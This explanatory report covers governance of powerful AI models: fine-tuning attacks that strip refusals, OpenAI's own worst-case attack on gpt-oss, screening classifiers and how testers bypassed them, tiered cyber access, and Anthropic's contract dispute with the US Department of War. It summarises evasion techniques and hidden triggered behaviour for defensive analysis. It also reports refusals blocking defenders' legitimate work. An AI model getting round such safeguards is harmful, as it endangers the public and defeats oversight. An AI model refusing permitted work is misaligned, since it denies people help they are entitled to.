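The strongest published result for data filtering shows why the budget matters. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 305 million tokens of text, after training them on 550 billion. The attack was therefore

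305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 1/1,800

of the original training. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. If each token takes about the same amount of computing in both stages, an attack as long as the whole of the original training would need

34 × 1,800 ≈ 61,000 chip-hours.

A person with two chips would need about three and a half years for this. An organisation with 1,000 chips, which many governments could buy or rent, would need about two and a half days. The experiment therefore shows that the restriction resists fine-tuning on a small budget, but it is little evidence that the restriction would resist fine-tuning on a state's budget.

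Comparing the attack with all 550 billion tokens of the original training data understates its size in one respect, because most of that data had nothing to do with biology, while the attack used only papers on the sensitive subject. It may be fairer to compare the attack with the text that the filter removed. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, which covered 500 billion tokens. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, and the attack used about 0.7% of that number. But much of the removed text was harmless, so nobody knows how much of it an attacker would have to replace.

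A fine-tuning attack requires suitable text as well as computing. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars in computing, but they think it is unclear whether finding the text is a serious obstacle.

Resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps may be enough to stop an amateur who gives up after an afternoon, unless someone else publishes a modified copy. A professional team can repeat the attack until it works. A state with its own AI developers may not need to attack the model, because it could train a new one. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude anyone with the budget to do that from their definition of an attacker, since no change to the released weights could prevent it.

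A developer should therefore report resistance together with its conditions, for example, "Harmfulness stayed below 0.2 through 300 million tokens of training and 40 attempts, with no more than a 10% loss of general ability." An official can compare that claim with a particular threat, which the label "tamper-resistant" alone doesn't allow.

### Fine-tuning as a service

A malicious customer can also weaken refusals through a hosting company's fine-tuning service. But the customer uploads examples without ever holding the weights, so the company can intervene at any stage.

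A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the uploaded examples and reject harmful ones. During training, it can add examples of correct refusals or give less weight to suspicious data. Afterwards, it can repeat the safety tests, repair a model that fails them, or decline to run it. It can also keep its filters and monitoring in place while the customer uses the model. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning need this kind of central control, so they are mainly useful to these companies.

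Screening the training data is not enough by itself. Researchers have shown that customers can disguise harmful data to pass a company's checks, and Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of such disguises as an unsolved problem. Testing the finished model catches some of what screening misses, but routine tests may not reveal behaviour that an attacker has trained to appear only under particular conditions.

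Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the company can limit how long an attacker's training runs, how much data it accepts and how many attempts a customer gets. A defence that fails against an unlimited attacker may be good enough within those limits. Hossain and colleagues tried a deliberately weak attack, with little training and few harmful examples, and adjusted the defences to resist it. One defence, Booster, cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 whatever the defence's settings.

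Limits and screening also affect honest customers. A company that makes antidotes may want to fine-tune a model on its toxicology reports, and a filter could easily mistake this for an attempt to restore dangerous knowledge. The hosting company can ask who the customer is and approve the data by hand, but this takes staff time and someone who understands toxicology.

A developer that plans to release a model's weights later may have a reason to screen fine-tuning data less strictly. Casper and colleagues describe fine-tuning services as a possible trial stage before an open release, in which the developer watches what people try to do with the model. If the developer blocks harmful data during the trial, it learns less about what people will do once they have the weights. If it allows the data, some customers will have a harmful model for a while, but the developer can still switch it off.

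## Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and the faulty copies keep working. Casper and colleagues point out that because modified copies pass through many hands, often in several countries, it is hard to weigh the benefits of a release against its harms even afterwards. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

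The decision also has to account for methods that nobody has invented yet. A little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can already lift some models well above their advertised abilities. A model that seems safe to release today could become dangerous next year, when someone connects it to better tools. A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release it, so waiting has some value when the evidence is unclear, though it harms the people who would have put the model to good use.

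### Estimating the worst case

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented decision of this kind. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. High is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat.

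OpenAI's researchers answered the first question by attacking the model themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their hypothetical attacker as a skilled team that can collect its own data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, which few real attackers could match.

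They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on a mixture of biology questions, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that published solutions.

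The biology training had a large effect on some tests. On written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average.

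Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use the browser. An attacker with much less money than the one they imagined could do both.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker must carry out several steps in sequence, every model failed every task unless it received hints. gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

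OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below High, and the company released gpt-oss.

### How far the result can be trusted

The conclusion depends on where OpenAI put the threshold, which outsiders can't check. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it adopted. One was to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share or explain them. Where the threshold sits matters because o3 was already close to it. According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations, all except the one on finding mistakes in protocols.

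METR's review was limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

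Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They report, however, that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. An attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the texts. But the same result suggests that the filter had removed little that mattered, and Casper and colleagues cite it as a case of ineffective filtering.

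Despite these limits, OpenAI's testing was more thorough than any its competitors reported. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Documents for six of the families included at least a sentence or two on choosing safer training data, but only the gpt-oss documents described tampering tests, and none mentioned releasing a model in stages. Some developers may have done work they didn't report.

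Meta, by contrast, left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests when it released Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend because one expert can publish an altered copy for everyone else to use.

A much larger release followed in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public. It also reports that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework, and promises a full evaluation report. The announcement doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning, though safety training is the kind of protection that fine-tuning removes most easily. The gpt-oss study remains the clearest published example of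 a developer attacking its own model before release.

### What a release adds to models already public

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, or how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. If an equally capable model is available for download, withholding another one does not reduce the risk.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them did about as well as the released gpt-oss. The exception was a new test built from laboratory protocols that weren't available online, where gpt-oss clearly outperformed all three, with or without the extra training. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

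The strength of this argument depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Casper and colleagues give a lag of 6 to 12 months, based on earlier studies. In 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put it at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates use different measures, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed. The lag in biology may also differ from the lag on general tests.

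Even the longest estimate is short. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product launched in July 2025, as having High capability in biology. If open models trailed by 4 to 12 months in biology too, an open model would have matched it between November 2025 and July 2026. The next developer to release the weights of a model that capable could then argue that the release added little to what was already available.

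The same reasoning can therefore justify each new release in turn. Suppose developers regard an advance of up to 4 points on a 100-point test as small, and models become seriously dangerous 30 points above today's best open model. Eight releases, each 4 points better than the last, would raise the level by 32 points. Each would count as a small advance, and nobody would have decided to release a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could do this by setting a ceiling in advance, or by always comparing its models with what people could do at a fixed date.

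Marginal risk also depends on how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, so a new model could add risk even if it is no more capable than existing ones. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which would normally require a data centre, but Meta and Apple have adapted it to run on two desktop computers. This is practical because the model uses only 42 billion of those parameters at a time. A large model's size therefore prevents fewer people from running it than it used to.

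### What a licence can forbid

A developer that releases weights can still attach conditions to their use, though some attach almost none. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. OpenAI chose the same licence for gpt-oss. Meta's policy for Llama 4, by contrast, forbids military and warfare uses, espionage and the development of weapons. Meta says the custom licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

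European law gives developers a reason to prefer permissive licences. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. A licence that forbids military use may not qualify as open source, so a developer that adds this restriction could lose the exemption.

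The company that granted a licence is normally the one that has to enforce it. It must find out about the breach, prove that the user's model derives from its own, and find a court whose rulings the user will obey. Researchers have developed ways to work out from a model's weights which models it derives from, and to test whether two models were trained independently. But an army that has broken a licence is unlikely to hand over its weights for inspection. A developer can also build a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into a model, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression.

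Meta's experience with Llama shows how little a licence can do against a foreign military. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes belonging to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Their paper described a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. But it had no practical way to stop the researchers or take the model back, and the public learned of the project only because the researchers had published their work.

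A few days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They needed permission because Meta's policy prohibited military use for everyone. Until then, the prohibition had probably restricted the US military more than the Chinese military, because an American contractor with a legal department would have taken it seriously.

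The Chinese project doesn't show that Llama gave China's army a significant advantage. It produced a research model based on an old version of Llama, and the army could now choose from several strong Chinese open-weight models. Meta seems less concerned about Chinese users than its 2024 reply might suggest. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good thing, according to TechCentral.ie.

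Licences work better on companies that want to stay within the law, and they give websites a reason to remove copies that break the terms. But they can also discourage useful work. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers have terms that hinder good-faith safety testing, one of the main benefits of releasing the weights.

### The case for open weights

Much of what the public knows about the weaknesses of safety training comes from open-weight models. Researchers outside the companies couldn't have run most of the tampering tests without the weights, because the tests required changing the models. When DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could study the internal workings of a model close to the frontier. A company that keeps its weights private can still give researchers access, but it chooses who gets it and may control what they publish, as OpenAI did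 with METR.

Open weights can also prevent a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this argument when the company released the model. He wrote that a small number of companies or institutions shouldn't control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in this view, because Meta's main competitors sell access to closed models. His company also applies it selectively. Meta has kept its newer and more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, although the most capable model matters most if the aim is to spread power. TechCentral.ie reports that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

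Even with the weights, businesses may need significant computing resources and technical expertise to run large models at scale, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Many users will therefore still depend on a hosting company. But at least seven companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so a customer who has a dispute with one can move to another.

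Governments also have reason to want open weights, because they can then use a model without depending on a foreign company. A health ministry that relies on a company's hosted model could lose access because of sanctions, a change of policy or a dispute between the two countries. If it runs its own copy, it can keep working and doesn't have to send patients' records abroad. A defence ministry has the same reasons, and its own copy would also free it from the company's rules on targeting or surveillance. A developer can't limit this independence to governments it trusts, because a regime it would have refused to serve can download the same file as a small democracy that fears being cut off.

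The decision depends partly on which harm the developer is worried about. Other models can already help with translation, planning and most conventional military work, and the benefits of openness are large. For biological weapons, the harm from a single misuse could outweigh many benefits.

### Between full release and none

A developer can release the weights of one model and keep a stronger one closed, as Meta has done with Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. This gives researchers and businesses a good model to work with and keeps the newest abilities under the company's control. It works as a safety measure only if the company judges the weaker model on its own risks, because being weaker than the company's best model doesn't guarantee safety when the best is improving quickly.

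The developer can also give the weights to a small group of vetted users first. Outside testers can attack the model before the public has it, and the developer can fix what they find or cancel the wider release. However, any recipient could leak the weights, so the developer should share only a model whose leak it could tolerate.

One proposal is split deployment, in which most of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The developer can cut off a user by closing the connection, but the two parts have to exchange data for every word the model produces, which slows the model down. Casper and colleagues add that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and that little is known about how the difficulty depends on that part's size. Two other ideas are further from practical use. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which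 many users don't have. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the developer could release an encrypted model and control its inputs. Current versions can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a release in which users can train most of the weights, but the developer protects a small, safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The method is meant to keep the model safe when someone fine-tunes the rest on harmful data. The proposal excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may rule out a casual user, but an intelligence service would have the resources to try it.

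A developer can also host a model for a fixed period before releasing the weights. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, so other developers may soon publish something similar anyway, and the delay is most useful if people spend it preparing. Software companies could use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers get an unrestricted copy. Biological defences take longer to build than software patches, so a four-month delay would do little for them. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and they call for broader investment in making society resilient to biological and cyber attacks.

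## Controlling access to a hosted model

A developer that hosts a model can add controls around it and change them without retraining it. The developer can screen each conversation with a classifier, check who its customers are, suspend users who break the rules, and give vetted users access to more of the model's abilities.

### How a screening classifier works

A screening classifier works like the classifiers that filter training data, but it scores requests and replies instead of documents. To build its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of what it allows and forbids in a subject such as chemical weapons. It then uses language models to write example conversations of both kinds, and trains a smaller model to tell them apart.

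*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks conversations when a classifier scores them above a threshold. At the chosen threshold, the classifier would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The original system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for replies. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on faster screening, collects Anthropic's published figures. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

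Testers later got past this system by scattering a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. The disguises made the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

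They responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request. This made screening take more computation, so they added a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already done most of the work. In the final version, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

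The researchers paid people to try to get each version to answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted a bypass as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
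| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious bypass of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, for the version with two classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

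Other companies also use checks that need little computing to decide which cases need more. In the design studied in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a language model rechecks only the cases where the probe's score is neither clearly low nor clearly high. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs that assessment without delaying the reply. A harmful reply may then reach the user before the assessment has finished.

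### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous. A classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9% of alarms that are real.

Most of the classifier's alarms would be false despite its low error rates, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to 1. Halving the false alarm rate would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 1.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless conversations.

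The company has to decide what to do about the thousand innocent users it flags. Reviewing the alarms from a million conversations would take about 84 hours at five minutes each, and the reviewer would need to understand the subject. Blocking the reply automatically takes much less work, and an innocent user loses only an answer. Suspending every flagged account would be far harsher, and the company would punish about 100 innocent customers for each attacker.

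A company should therefore want more evidence before suspending anyone, such as a pattern over several conversations. Even a pattern can mislead, since a toxicologist asks about poisons every day.

Anthropic chose a milder response for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When the classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be far more often than the 0.05% refusal rate in the table, partly because a session can contain many requests and the Fable classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. This arrangement reduces risk only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer the flagged requests.

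### One set of weights, two levels of access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) but different safeguards. Fable is available to the public and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer of these blocks, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water supplies. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a security team breaks into a system with its owner's permission. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes fixing known flaws. Fable's classifiers should block the first two categories. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless,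 a practice it calls a safety margin.

Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule is a rough substitute for knowing who is asking, and it will sometimes stop an honest researcher.

In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over its blocked requests. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working attack on a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. Only the controls around the model therefore protect the public from this ability.

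Those controls also hinder cyber defenders. Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals, including to Mythos 5.1. The company tested the levels on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, with ten simulated cyber operations and five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

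| Access | Intended users | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The public | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams and some individual researchers | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The Red Team result, 68%, is almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. For tasks like these, the classifiers no longer restrict a customer with Red Team access, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware. Specialized Access, the highest level, is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight operating systems.

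### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also set different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), Astra can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. The public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to create even a demonstration attack, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

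Vetted members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, are due to receive more of these features later. The staggered release frustrated users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Altman apologised.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives more detailed figures for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ordinary version responded to 1.5% of advanced cyber requests. Daybreak Blue, the lower level of vetted access, removes the filters outside the model, but this raised the rate only to 2.0%. Nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model's own training.

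To give vetted users more, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% of the requests and is available through Daybreak Red, the higher level. Anthropic can serve both groups with one set of weights, which is simpler. But if somebody copies those weights and the model has few refusals of its own, all of Anthropic's protection against these uses disappears. A thief who took the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol would first have to remove its refusals, though fine-tuning often makes that easy.

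### Who decides who is trusted

The company decides most applications itself. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It also requires users to make a legal declaration that their work is authorised. Anthropic accepts individual researchers for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting flaws, but doesn't admit individuals to Red Team Access. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

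An identity document establishes an applicant's name, a record of reporting security flaws shows how they have behaved, and permission from a system's owner authorizes work on that system only. None of this proves what the applicant will do next. A bank's security department can supply all of this evidence more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software.

The companies have differed over how many people to admit. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, while OpenAI planned to verify a wider range of users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A small group is easier to watch, but defenders outside it must protect their systems with weaker tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power for AI companies,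 since they now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. The companies also sell the models, so they have a commercial reason to approve a large customer.

A government can overrule a company's decision about who may use its model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how to exploit a flaw.

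Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and argued that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale could help a company and a government agree on when to withdraw a model, although Anthropic has an interest in having most jailbreaks rated as minor.

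### How attackers get around access controls

An attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying this and other methods. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In four sessions, though, they produced one by combining Fable's answers to innocent-looking requests with work from a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects such models to do about as well without Fable's help.

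A classifier that reads one conversation can't recognise a plan spread over several. To help find such plans, Anthropic introduced a rule in June 2026 to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, though it has since let some organisations use those models without retention. Stored records are also less useful when an attacker divides the work between two companies' models, because neither company sees all of it.

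Vetting fails if the wrong person gets hold of an approved account. In September 2026, OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login. A key can stop someone who has stolen a password, but not an approved user who lends the account to a friend or runs a request for them. The company may notice unusual activity and suspend the account, but by then the user may already have the answer.

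A developer loses all these controls when a government customer runs the model on its own closed network, and the customer controls any checks that remain.

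## Setting limits in a contract with a military

A developer can shape a model through training before it goes onto a military's closed network, but any limit on how the military then uses it has to go into a contract. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over two such limits is the best-documented case because both sides had to file evidence in court.

### How the dispute began

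US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy that applied to the department was looser than the one for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

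The department worked under these terms without calling them a security risk. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave the company a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into more of the department's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

The disagreement began in the autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use"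 wording into every department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent the winter exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

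Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

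### The department's case

The department's main argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because the President and the officials he appoints answer to voters for how the country fights, and Congress and the courts set the limits. An "all lawful uses" clause leaves that arrangement as it is. A supplier's own limit adds a rule that no legislature passed, and an army that relied on ten AI companies could have to check ten different sets of rules before it acted.

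Private limits may also hinder an operation. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An officer facing a missile attack may not have time to call, and secrecy rules may prevent him from explaining why he needs the exception.

A company could also train a restriction into a new model without disclosing it, and the department's tests might miss it. Lawfare reports that the government feared that undisclosed guardrails, based on the company's private view of morality, could put soldiers and civilians at risk. The department argued that ending its own purchases would not solve this, because contractors also build Claude into the products they sell to it.

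Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, has defended the department throughout the litigation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier takes the business and then reserves control over lawful military uses, because commanders who depend on its product can't be certain what it will do.

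### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that a model may be unable to do a task safely even when the law allows it. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company had trained and tested the model, so it knew more than its customer about where the model was likely to fail.

Anthropic is concerned that existing surveillance law predates what AI has made possible. An agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records, far too many for its staff to read, and a model might let it combine them into a profile of every person in a city. Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

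Anthropic denies that either limit gives it a veto. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two limits allowed almost all military work, and the department had operated under them for two years. It could still buy a different model for the uses Anthropic excluded, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

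Finally, Anthropic had stated its limits openly before the department agreed to anything. A customer can plan around a restriction written into a contract. The supply-chain laws are meant for suppliers who hide something in the product, and in Anthropic's view, a company that says in advance what it won't support does the opposite.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Neither Anthropic nor Thayer claims that the department has to buy Claude or that Anthropic has to sell it. They disagree about whether a supplier can exclude some lawful uses when it sells a general-purpose model, and about what the government may do to a supplier that insists on those exclusions.

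### What Anthropic could enforce

In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The company has no access to a deployed model, and the model's weights don't change while it is in use. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government produced no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on the claim. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

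The same facts make the two limits weak, because those limits exist only in the contract. Even the risk scores that Claude Gov records for each prompt stay with the customer. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper or a whistleblower. It could then have sued or withheld the next model, but the installed copy would have kept working.

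The department could have broken these limits unnoticed, yet it fought hard over them. One likely reason is that its lawyers and contractors take written terms seriously, as American contractors probably did with Meta's licence for Llama. A written ban may therefore stop a project before anyone writes a prompt.

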